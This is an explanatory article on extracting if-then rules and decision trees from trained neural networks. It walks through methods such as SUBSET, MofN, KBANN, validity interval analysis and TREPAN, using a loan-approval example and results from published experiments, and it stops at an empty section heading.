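# Extracting rules and decision trees from trained neural networks

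## What does it mean to extract rules or a tree from a network?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a form a person can read, either a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a sequence of questions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks often predict well, but a person can learn very little from reading those numbers. The extracted model (the rules or tree) stands in for the network, and is useful only if it gives nearly the same answers and a reader can follow it.

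The first method dates from 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and counts 81 distinct methods. Many date from the 1990s. Work then slowed, which the reviewers tentatively attribute to fading interest in neural networks, and has picked up again in recent years. All but three of the 81 methods are meant to describe the whole network rather than explain individual decisions.

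### A network that decides on loans

Suppose a lender records five yes-or-no facts about each applicant: steady income, owning a home, a clean repayment record, having a landline, and large existing debts. The smallest network that can decide whether to approve a loan from these facts is a single unit. Each fact is an input, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a fixed number called the bias. It outputs 1 (approve) if the total is above zero and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

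*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis, works through a unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. These numbers also suit the lender if the weights apply, in order, to a steady income, a home, a good record, a landline and large debts. An applicant with a steady income, a home, a poor record and no large debts gets 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 and is approved. With large debts, the same applicant gets −3 and is refused. The landline has weight 0, so it never affects the decision.

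A single unit can only add up evidence. It cannot represent, for example, that large debts count against a renter but in favour of a homeowner, because the weight on debts has the same sign for everyone. To represent such patterns, a network needs hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output and compute intermediate quantities. In a feedforward network, values pass only forward, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. A unit's output value is called its activation. In most older networks, a smooth function such as the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), converts the unit's total t into an activation between 0 and 1.

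A network with a hidden layer can also make the same decision as the lender's single unit for all 32 possible applicants, although its wiring is different. The first hidden unit has only steady income as an input, with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2. The second has weights of 4 for the home, 4 for the clean record and −4 for the debts, and a bias of −2. The output unit has a weight of 4 for each hidden unit and a bias of −6, so it comes on only when both are on.

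Anyone can work this out on paper for a network with nine weights and biases. Craven gives several reasons why this is impossible for networks used in practice. A typical network of the 1990s already had hundreds or thousands of weights, and the effect of one input may depend on the values of others. A meaningful concept, such as "financial cushion", may be spread over many hidden units, each of which also helps represent several other concepts.

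### The same decisions as rules, a table and a tree

Translated into the lender's terms, the rules that Craven reads off the single unit are these:

- steady income, owns a home, clean record: approve
- steady income, owns a home, no large debts: approve
- steady income, clean record, no large debts: approve

A default answer, refuse, covers everyone else. Together the rules and the default make a rule set.

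A rule is true of a network if the network gives the rule's answer whatever the values of the facts the rule leaves out. The second rule meets this test. Steady income and a home contribute 10 and the bias subtracts 9, leaving 1. The two facts missing from the rule can't lower that total, because a clean record adds 4 and a landline adds nothing. The total therefore lies between 1 and 5, and the network always approves. If the rule omitted "no large debts", the total could fall to −3, so the shorter rule would be false.

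The three rules are equivalent to a single rule that approves an applicant if income is steady and at least two of the other three conditions hold (a home, a clean record, no large debts). The second part of this rule is an M-of-N condition, which is true when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Ordinary rules can always express the same thing, but often at much greater length. For example, "at least 5 of 10" takes 252 ordinary rules. M-of-N conditions also suit networks, because a unit with equal weights counts how many conditions hold. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, give the weights and bias for such a unit. The weights are +p for plain conditions, −p for negated ones, and zero for everything else. The bias is (0.5 + number of negated conditions − M) × p. With p = 4, M = 2 and one negated condition, the bias is −2, as in the lender's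 second hidden unit.

A decision tree covers the same ground by asking one thing at a time. Is income steady? If not, refuse. If so, does the applicant own a home? The next question depends on the answer, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the decision. A decision table lays the same tree flat, with one column for each path:

| Steady income? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
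| Owns a home? | – | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Clean record? | – | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Large debts? | – | – | no | yes | no | yes | – |
| **Decision** | refuse | approve | approve | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

*Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke's master's thesis from Darmstadt, describes a mechanical way to convert a tree into rules. Each leaf becomes one rule, and the answers on the path to it become the rule's conditions. The lender's tree gives seven rules, and no two apply to the same person. The three rules in the list above can overlap, since an ideal applicant satisfies all of them. Overlap is harmless as long as the rules give the same answer. If they can give different answers, the rule set needs a tie-break, either a ranking (use the first rule that fits) or a vote.

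### The task, and how to tell whether a method has done it

In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a comprehensible description that classifies cases as the network does. A little later, in his thesis, Craven asks only for a description that "closely approximates" the network's behaviour. Zilke and Hailesilassie (2016) repeat this softer wording in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*.

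The softening was sensible because a perfect match is always possible, at least for a network with yes-or-no inputs and a fixed set of answers. Someone can list every possible input with its output. For the lender that list has 32 lines, but with thirty facts per applicant it would have more than a billion, too many to help anyone understand the network. The difficulty is finding a description that both matches the network well and is readable, so the two qualities need separate measures.

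Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model gives the correct answer, such as whether the borrower repaid. Fidelity is the share on which the extracted model gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Researchers normally measure both on test cases kept out of training.

A tree's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the network. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 past loans, each with two possible answers, and the tree agrees with it on 95. On the other five, the tree gives the opposite answer, so it is right on only 85 loans if the network got all five right, and on 95 if the network got all five wrong. The tree's accuracy therefore lies between 85% and 95%, and in general it can differ from the network's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. Craven and Shavlik report a real case, a task of recognising promoters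 (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins). The tree from their query-based method, TREPAN, was right on 87.6% of test cases but agreed with its network on only 85.7%.

Fidelity also depends on which cases are used to measure it. Suppose a shorter tree approves only applicants who have a steady income and own a home. It agrees with the network on 28 of the 32 possible kinds of applicant, or 87.5%. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the network refuses 24 of the 32 kinds, so a tree that refused everyone would score 75%. Real applicants are also not spread evenly across the 32 kinds. If a quarter of them are renters with steady incomes, clean records and no large debts, the shorter tree disagrees with the network on all of them, and its fidelity on real applicants is at most 75%.

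Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that comprehensibility is hard to measure, so they measure the tree's size instead. They count the questions in the tree and the symbols in those questions, where an ordinary question has one symbol and an M-of-N condition has N. The lender's tree has six questions and six symbols. With an M-of-N condition it needs two questions and four symbols, which makes it a third of the original size by questions or two thirds by symbols. Neither count shows whether a loan officer would find it easier to use. Zilke accepts that there are good objections to measuring size but still does so to allow comparison with earlier work, as does most of the field. Counting nodes does not test whether a tree meets an older, more demanding standard, which Craven quotes from Ryszard Michalski, that each component of a description should be graspable as a single "chunk" and translate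 directly into natural language.

### Why people want it

The most often mentioned motive is to check a model before relying on it. Towell and Shavlik argued in 1991 that, without explanations, it is hard to be confident in a network that works on a real problem. Hailesilassie mentions verification and hazard mitigation in safety-critical systems. In the lender's case, a readable tree would immediately show if approvals had come to depend on the landline.

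People may also want to learn from the model. A network may have found a relationship in the data that no specialist had noticed, and Craven points out that people can examine such a discovery only if the model is in a form they can read. Towell and Shavlik wanted to apply what a network had learned to related problems, which is difficult while the knowledge is in the weights. Rules are easier to reuse. For example, a bank can rewrite one as a database query and run it on all its customer records. Finally, some users have to justify a model or its decisions to others. Financial regulators require institutions to validate their risk models, as Zilke notes, and a lender may be legally required to tell an applicant why it refused them.

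These motives call for different extracted models. An auditor needs the network's mistakes reproduced faithfully, because a tree that corrects half of them hides what the auditor is trying to find. Someone looking for patterns in the data would welcome the corrections. Explaining a single refusal requires only the rule that applies to it, not a complete description of the network.

Some extraction methods train a tree on a network's answers. Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, objects that these methods relearn what the network has already learned, and from an imperfect source, when the tree could be trained directly on the data. Craven answers that on some problems networks generalise better than trees trained on the same data, and on those problems the network is the model worth understanding. That seems right, but it also means that the case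 for extraction is much weaker where a directly trained tree does just as well, unless the network is already in use and somebody has to account for it.

### The 1995 taxonomy and its disputed borders

Most surveys sort the methods by a five-dimensional scheme from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995).

The first is the language of the rules, which may be plain if-then, M-of-N, oblique, or fuzzy. Oblique rules test a weighted sum ("income minus half of debts is above 20,000"), and fuzzy rules use graded terms ("income is high and debts are low").

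The second, translucency, is how far a method looks inside the network. A decompositional method would write a rule for each hidden unit in the lender's network, write rules for the output in terms of the hidden units, and substitute the first set of rules into the second. A pedagogical method would ignore the network's internals, feed in applicants, record the decisions and learn rules from the record. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

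The third dimension is the quality of the rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if retraining the network from a different starting point yields rules that classify unseen cases the same way. The fourth dimension is the amount of computation needed, which for some methods grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The last is portability, meaning how widely a method can be applied. Some methods work on any model that returns an answer, while others work only on networks trained specially for extraction.

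Translucency gets nearly all the use, and it is also where the surveys contradict one another. Two methods from the early 1990s show the trouble. Towell and Shavlik's MofN groups a unit's similar weights together and writes M-of-N rules from the groups. Validity interval analysis, which Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, introduced, checks a candidate rule by working out what range of activations each unit could have if the rule's conditions held. Five works, among them Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, file the pair as follows:

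| | MofN | Validity interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Craven | local | global |
| Iqbal | decompositional | pedagogical |
| Zilke | eclectic | pedagogical |
| Zilke and colleagues | eclectic | pedagogical |
| El Mekkaoui and colleagues | decompositional | eclectic |

Craven's thesis calls methods local if they write rules for each unit and combine them, and global if they relate the outputs directly to the inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate "global" with pedagogical, yet they classify validity interval analysis, a global method on Craven's account, as eclectic. New methods are also labeled inconsistently. Iqbal's algorithm fits a small decision tree to every unit and then merges the trees, and Iqbal calls it eclectic. DeepRED also fits trees to units and merges the results, but Zilke and colleagues call it decompositional.

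Much of this disagreement comes from using one label to answer two questions: whether a method needs the network's weights or only its outputs, and whether its rules connect neighbouring layers or link inputs directly to outputs. Validity interval analysis needs the weights, because it propagates ranges of activation through them, but the rules it checks link inputs directly to outputs. It is therefore not pedagogical in the first sense, though there is some reason to call it pedagogical in the second.

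For a user, whether a method needs access to the network's weights matters more than how a survey classifies it. A lender that rents a scoring network from a vendor can usually submit applicants' data and read the decisions but cannot see the weights. It therefore cannot use MofN or validity interval analysis, which both require them.

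## How were rules first read from a network's weights?

The earliest methods treat each unit in a trained network as a switch. They assume its activation is always close to 1 (on) or 0 (off), so a link carries either its full weight to the next unit or nothing. Whether the receiving unit comes on then depends only on which of its incoming links are active. The unit is therefore a Boolean rule, which gives a yes-or-no answer from yes-or-no conditions, and extraction means finding the conditions that guarantee a yes. The lender's single unit, for example, comes on whenever its weighted sum exceeds its threshold of 9, which is the bias with its sign reversed.

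Logistic units behave like switches only when the sum is far from the threshold. A sum that exceeds it by 1 gives an activation of 0.73. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, consider it a mild assumption that units are either on or off, because a steeper logistic function makes it nearly true. Multiplying the excess by 5 raises the activation from 0.73 to 0.99. In a network trained with the ordinary function, though, intermediate activations can matter. Suppose both hidden units in the lender's two-layer network have an activation of 0.7. Rules that treat them as fully on give the output unit a sum of 8, above its threshold of 6, and approve the loan. The actual sum is 5.6, so the network refuses it.

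### Searching for sets of links

In 1988 Saito and Nakano searched for such conditions in a network for medical diagnosis. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), Fu presented the KT algorithm, which finds rules that confirm a conclusion and rules that exclude it. Fu tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, to represent the approach in comparisons.

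SUBSET first looks for sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than the threshold. In the lender's unit, the positive links are steady income (6), a home (4) and a clean record (4). None exceeds the threshold of 9 alone, but income with a home reaches 10, as does income with a clean record, and all three reach 14. For each of these sets, SUBSET then looks for negative links that could switch the unit off. Large debts subtract 4, which is enough to cancel the surplus of 1 in either pair but not the surplus of 5 when all three facts hold. The pairs therefore need the extra condition "no large debts" and the set of three does not, which gives the lender's three rules again.

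The signs of the weights narrow the search. Activations are never negative, so a positive link can only help turn the unit on and a negative link can only help turn it off. The search therefore never has to consider a rule such as "approve if the repayment record is poor". It only has to decide whether to include each link's condition, but *n* links still have 2ⁿ subsets, which is 128 for seven links and more than a billion for thirty. In one of the DNA networks that Towell and Shavlik studied, each unit in the first hidden layer has 228 inputs.

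Early researchers used shortcuts to make the search manageable. One was to try the largest weights first, as Duch explains in the lecture notes *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*. If the strongest link cannot exceed the threshold alone, no other single link can. Another was to cap the number of conditions in a rule. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. A cap can also exclude rules that matter. Towell and Shavlik calculated that in one of their DNA problems, even the lowest safe cap could require considering more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead, and accepted that the result would only approximate the network.

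The list of ordinary rules can be very long, as it is for "at least 5 of 10", so a faster search would not remove the difficulty.

### Grouping links that do the same job

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET often produced several rules that could be written as a single M-of-N condition. In one of their examples, four rules about the conditions B, C, D and E reduce to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Their MofN algorithm looks for such conditions directly, treating links of about the same weight as interchangeable.

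Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the procedure with a unit that has a threshold of 10.9 and seven incoming links. The links from A, C and F have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four have weights between 1.0 and 1.2. MofN takes six steps:

1. It groups links of similar weight. Each link starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with a group of three strong links and a group of four weak ones.
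2. It gives every link in a group the group's average weight, in this case 6.1 and 1.1.
3. It removes groups that have no bearing on whether the unit comes on. The weak group goes.
4. It freezes the weights and retrains the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when each unit comes on. During this step it uses the steeper logistic function, which keeps the units close to switches.
5. It writes what remains as a rule: the unit is on if 6.1 × (how many of A, C and F are true) is more than 10.9.
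6. It removes the arithmetic where possible, which leaves "at least 2 of A, C and F".

Removing the weak group is safe for any threshold between 10.5 and 12.2. With one strong link active, the four weak links can raise the sum only to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is not enough to turn the unit on. Two active strong links reach 12.2 without any weak ones. If the threshold were 10, one strong link and all four weak ones would turn the unit on, so the weak group would have to stay. Zero to three strong links and zero to four weak links can be active, so there are only 20 cases to check, compared with 128 subsets in SUBSET's search.

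MofN also has a less strict test for removing groups. It runs the training examples through the network, sets each group's contribution to zero in turn, and drops the group if this never changes whether the unit is on or off. A dropped group might still affect the unit on inputs unlike the training examples, so the resulting rules can differ from the network on those inputs.

The last step, which removes the arithmetic, can turn one rule into several. Towell and Shavlik give the rule 10 < 5.1 × (how many of B, C, D and E are true) + 3.5 × (how many of X, Y and Z are true). It becomes three rules, which require two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all of the second. When removing the arithmetic would take more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted sum. MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, while SUBSET's grows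 exponentially.

### Networks that start out as rules

Ordinary training does not sort weights into neat groups, so MofN needs a network whose weights start out grouped. The KBANN system, which Towell and Shavlik describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, builds one from rules written by an expert, even if the rules are incomplete or partly wrong. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link into it. The weights and biases match Alexander and Mozer's formula for M-of-N units with p = 4. If a rule requires all its conditions, M is the number of conditions. A rule requiring steady income, a home, a clean record and no large debts therefore has a threshold of 10. An applicant who meets every condition scores 12 and passes. Losing the home or taking on large debts lowers the score to 8, which is too low to pass.

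The threshold is 2 when any one of several conditions is enough. Two longer rules with the same conclusion each need their own unit, because a shared unit could add up conditions from both rules. For example, if one rule needs conditions 1 to 3 and the other needs 4 to 7, a shared unit that comes on when conditions 4 to 7 all hold would also come on when only 1, 3, 4 and 7 hold.

The network initially gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero between neighbouring levels, so that training can bring in facts the expert left out. Training uses backpropagation, the standard procedure, which calculates how each weight contributed to the output errors and adjusts it to reduce them.

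This starting point makes extraction easier in two ways. The weights begin at 4, −4 or about 0 and remain loosely clustered after training. The hidden units also have names, so an extracted rule can refer to a concept from the expert's rules instead of "hidden unit 7". The names remain useful only if training largely preserves the units' meanings. Towell and Shavlik found that it usually does, but they warn that when the starting rules lack a necessary concept, training often changes an existing unit to represent it, so the extracted rule has a misleading name.

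### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the methods on two problems in molecular biology. The promoter data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other stretches of DNA, each 57 letters long. Each position had one input for each of the four possible letters, which gives the 228 inputs. The second problem was to recognise splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when making a protein. For this they drew 1,000 examples at random from a collection of 3,190. They built the starting networks from biologists' rules, which were poor classifiers on their own. The promoter rules rejected all 106 examples, so they were right on half of them, and the splice-junction rules were right on 61%.

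In each experiment, Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They repeated this ten times. They also ran C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data and can turn them into rules.

On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET and from C4.5, which learns directly from the data. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the network did not differ significantly in accuracy, while SUBSET did much worse.

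SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. When Towell and Shavlik trained a network with about 3,000 links on all the promoter examples, MofN described it in nine rules. MofN's rules also agreed with the networks more often, on 99% of promoter examples and 93% of splice-junction examples, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. Those rates are for the networks' training examples, and agreement was much lower where the network was wrong.

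Towell and Shavlik call the set of nine rules "somewhat murky". One rule recognises a binding site when 3.0 × (matches among four specified letters) + 1.8 × (matches among two others) exceeds 10. A reader has to work out that this means all four letters of the first group, or any three of them with at least one of the other two. The rules were still of biological interest, because they showed that the trained network ignored one of the starting requirements, that a promoter have a certain "conformation", a pattern meant to reflect the twist of the DNA. Other learning programs also discarded or seldom used this requirement, which suggests that it was a weakness in the biological theory.

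In earlier experiments, MofN's promoter rules had been more accurate than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training examples too closely. Removing weak links would remove some of what the network had learned from those patterns. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules' advantage disappeared, as expected if overfitting was the cause.

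Promoter recognition also suits the method unusually well. A protein can attach to a promoter once enough of several possible bonds form. This is an M-of-N condition, which C4.5 cannot easily express. Towell and Shavlik give this as one possible reason for MofN's advantage and call for tests on a broader range of problems.

They also used artificial problems whose correct rules they knew, to test how much errors in the starting rules matter. One problem was to recognise robots with exactly two of six listed features. The researchers corrupted the correct rule in 15 ways before building the networks. In seven cases, the network could not learn even its training examples, although an ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the problem. In the other eight, MofN recovered the correct rules. Starting from rules therefore makes a network easier to read, but bad rules can prevent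 it from learning the task.

### Proving a rule for the whole network

Thrun designed validity interval analysis for networks that were not built with rule extraction in mind. It therefore does not assume that units are either on or off, and it accepts a proposed rule only if it can prove that the rule always holds for the network.

The proof works by contradiction. To test the rule "steady income, owns a home, no large debts: approve" on the lender's two-layer network, the analysis fixes those three inputs, lets the other two range from 0 to 1, and assumes that the network refuses the loan. It then calculates the possible activations of each unit. The first hidden unit depends only on income and has an activation of 0.88. The second has an activation between 0.88 and almost 1, depending on the repayment record. The output unit's sum is therefore at least 7.0, but a refusal requires 6 or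 less, so the network cannot refuse the loan and the rule holds.

Without the condition "no large debts", the proof fails. Large debts can reduce the second hidden unit's activation to 0.12, so assuming a refusal no longer leads to a contradiction. The analysis can still work backward from the refusal to limits on the inputs. A refusal requires the two hidden units to total at most 1.5, and the first contributes 0.88, so the second can be at most 0.62. For a homeowner, this is possible only if the value for debts is at least 0.38 and the value for a clean record is at most 0.62. Both are yes-or-no facts, so the homeowners with steady incomes whom the network turns down are exactly those with large debts and a poor record.

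In larger networks, Thrun calculates the ranges with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The logistic function is not linear, but it always rises, so any range of activations corresponds to a range of sums, which makes the constraints between two neighbouring layers linear. A forward pass finds the smallest and largest sum each unit in the upper layer can receive, and a backward pass finds the smallest and largest activation each unit in the lower layer can have. Repeating the passes can narrow the ranges but never widen them. If a range becomes empty, the rule is proved.

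The method still needs rules to test. Thrun's main approach starts with a rule that covers only one input, which is trivially correct, and gradually widens the allowed range of each feature as long as the proof succeeds. Another approach starts with a general rule, such as "every input belongs to this class", and splits it into narrower ones whenever the proof fails.

Thrun tried the first approach on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, how the angles of a robot arm's five joints determine the position of its tip. The arm stood on a table, and the rules had to separate safe joint settings from those that would drive the tip into the table. One rule was simply that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. It covered 17.1% of all possible settings. Such broad rules soon ran out:

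| Rules extracted | Average share of settings covered per rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Each rule is accurate, since it comes with a proof, but there are too many rules. A rule that gives a range for each joint describes a box in the space of settings, and the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved. Boxes near the boundary have to be small, and no finite number of them can fill the space up to it. A person could use the first few rules but not ten thousand, and even ten thousand leave 15.6% of settings undecided.

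### Distributed representations and deeper networks

Rules for single units make sense only if each unit has a meaning. KBANN networks can have several levels of hidden units because the starting rules give each unit a meaning. An ordinary network may spread a concept over many units, so the rule for any one of them describes only an unnamed part of the concept. Treating units as switches also introduces small errors, and Thrun points out that these can accumulate in deep networks.

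Validity interval analysis avoids both problems but has others. It solves many linear programs for each rule it tests, which can be slow. It also analyses each layer of weights separately and records only the range of values each unit can take. Hidden units that share inputs cannot take every combination of values within their ranges, so the analysis may allow for combinations that never occur and fail to prove a true rule. Each additional layer can add to this problem, and the robot-arm network had only one hidden layer. Thrun suggested analysing several layers together with non-linear methods, but warned that efficient ones might accept false rules. He also doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

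## How does querying a network grow a tree?

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995, needs only a network's outputs, so even a lender that rents its scoring network can use it. It treats extraction as an ordinary problem of learning the network's behaviour. It submits inputs, called queries, to the network and builds a decision tree from the outputs.

Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree grows, and querying a network solves this problem. A program such as C4.5 chooses each question using the training examples that reach that point in the tree, and every question divides them further. With 272 patients, a balanced tree has about 17 left in each branch after four questions, so chance patterns can easily decide the fifth. A network can label any number of new inputs with little computation. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose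 each question. If only 17 real patients reached a branch, it generated another 983 for the network to label.

### Growing the tree

TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their recorded outcomes with the network's outputs. For example, it labels a borrower who defaulted "approve" if the network's output was "approve". The tree starts as a single leaf, and TREPAN grows it by replacing leaves with questions.

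It always expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one leaf, which agrees with the network on 95% of them, and 10% reach another, which agrees on 70%. The scores are 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. TREPAN expands the smaller leaf first, because it is responsible for disagreements on 3% of all applicants and the larger one for only 2%. When Craven later compared this order with adding a whole level at a time, fidelity was about the same on six problems. The main benefit is that a user can stop the tree at any size.

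To choose a question for a leaf, TREPAN needs inputs that would reach it. Suppose the path to the leaf requires a steady income and at least two of a home, a clean record and no large debts. TREPAN sets steady income to "yes". It then picks from the other three conditions at random, favouring those more common in the training data, until two hold. It draws values for the remaining features at random, according to how often each occurs in the training data. For numerical features, it draws from a smoothed version of the training values. TREPAN never uses the same feature in two M-of-N questions on one path, because it can be hard to find an input that satisfies several questions with features in common.

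TREPAN starts with questions about single features and scores each by gain ratio, C4.5's measure of how much a question reduces uncertainty about the answer, adjusted for how the question divides the cases. It then adds conditions to the best question, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, as long as the score improves. Suppose the lender's tree already has a question about steady income, and the eight combinations of home, record and debts are equally common among applicants who have it. A question about the home alone scores 0.19. "At least 1 of home, clean record" scores 0.38. Adding "no large debts" and raising M to 2 gives the lender's M-of-N condition, which separates approvals from refusals perfectly and scores 1. The version in Craven's thesis uses plain information gain, without the adjustment, and keeps the two best candidates at each step instead of one.

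A node remains a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same answer for nearly all inputs that reach it. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs get the same answer. If the network gives the same answer for every input tested, 52 inputs are enough, according to the formula in Craven's thesis. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions, the number in a full tree four levels deep.

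This test is much weaker than the proofs that validity interval analysis provides, because it allows some exceptions and covers only inputs like those TREPAN draws. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from agreement on every possible input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) considers checks over every possible input for networks of ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For rules whose conditions combine linear inequalities, checking whether a rule always holds is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

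### Results on four problems

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease (303 patients), promoters (468 stretches of DNA), regions of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples) and the voting records of 435 members of Congress. They compared it with C4.5, which learned from the original data:

| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
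|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. M-of-N questions alone do not explain the higher accuracy, because ID2-of-3, which learns trees with such questions directly from the data, reached only 74.6% on heart disease.

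The difference in size is less clear. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155, and TREPAN's was still smaller when Craven and Shavlik counted the symbols in the questions (36 against 155). On the other three problems, TREPAN's trees had fewer questions but slightly or considerably more symbols. On promoters, for example, TREPAN's had 23.8 symbols and C4.5's had 11.2.

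Promoters also gave the lowest fidelity. According to Craven, this is because the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which a small tree cannot reproduce. All the networks were small, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. TREPAN does not use the hidden units, so it can run on a much larger network without modification, but these results do not show how faithful its trees would be.

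### Applicants who do not exist

TREPAN's main weakness is that it draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution. Suppose half of a lender's applicants own homes, every homeowner has a landline and no renter does. If TREPAN draws these two features independently, half of its queries describe homeowners without landlines or renters with them. No such people appeared in the training data, so the network's answers about them may be arbitrary, yet TREPAN will use some of the tree's questions to reproduce them.

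TREPAN partly remedies this by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if they differ significantly from the distributions higher in the tree. If all the homeowners in the training data have landlines, then once the tree splits on home ownership, the examples generated for the homeowner branch will have landlines too. In Craven's experiments, however, re-estimating the distributions made almost no difference to fidelity.

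Other variations mattered more. When Craven drew every feature uniformly from its range, fidelity fell considerably on three of six problems. Using only the training examples also gave worse trees on three problems, but it raised fidelity on a telephone data set from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven attributes this to strong dependencies between the features, which made the invented inputs misleading. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) tested ExTree, a later method similar to TREPAN, and reports that fidelity and accuracy both rose with the number of queries on an artificial problem based on a sine curve.

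Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, had the same difficulty with a different search method. They evolve rule sets by repeatedly combining and altering them, and keep those that best match a network's outputs. When they replaced the real inputs with random ones from within each feature's range, accuracy on held-out heart-disease data fell from 90.0% to 83.5% in one setting. On a much larger diabetes data set, it fell by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. They suspect that the network's decision boundaries are inaccurate where training data were sparse, and that the random inputs led the rules to reproduce those boundaries. These accuracy figures do not show how much fidelity changed.

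Such queries are necessary for finding out how the network would treat unusual applicants, and Craven accepts that uniform sampling is reasonable when the goal is equal fidelity everywhere. But uniform sampling wastes queries when the tree is meant to describe decisions about real applicants.

### Queries closer to the data

The simplest solution is to use real inputs whose correct answers nobody knows. A lender has no repayment record for applicants it turned down, so it cannot train a network on them in the usual way, but the trained network can still label them. Craven cites molecular biology, which has many DNA sequences that nobody has characterised.

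If real inputs are scarce, a method can generate similar ones. ANN-DT (Schmitz and colleagues, 1999) does this by sampling near the training examples. It also chooses the tree's questions in its own way, which *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes as analyzing how significantly each feature affects the network's responses.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fit a mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Within each cluster, the features vary independently, each following a normal distribution. Together, the clusters can still capture dependencies between features. For example, one cluster of homeowners with landlines and another of renters without them would reproduce the link between owning a home and having a landline.

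The method then samples actively, directing its queries to the leaf it is trying to split. It calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the conditions on the path, picks a cluster accordingly, and draws each feature from the range that the path allows. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from anywhere and discards those that do not reach the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches the leaf, collecting 1,000 usable queries takes about a million draws.

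Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those from CART, another standard tree learner, on 12 combinations of task and model, some of them control policies. Their trees had higher fidelity every time, though sometimes only slightly. For classifiers, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect agreement. When the model was a neural network, their trees scored 0.956 to CART's 0.949 on breast cancer and 0.997 to CART's 0.964 on skin diseases.

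### Why two runs can give different trees

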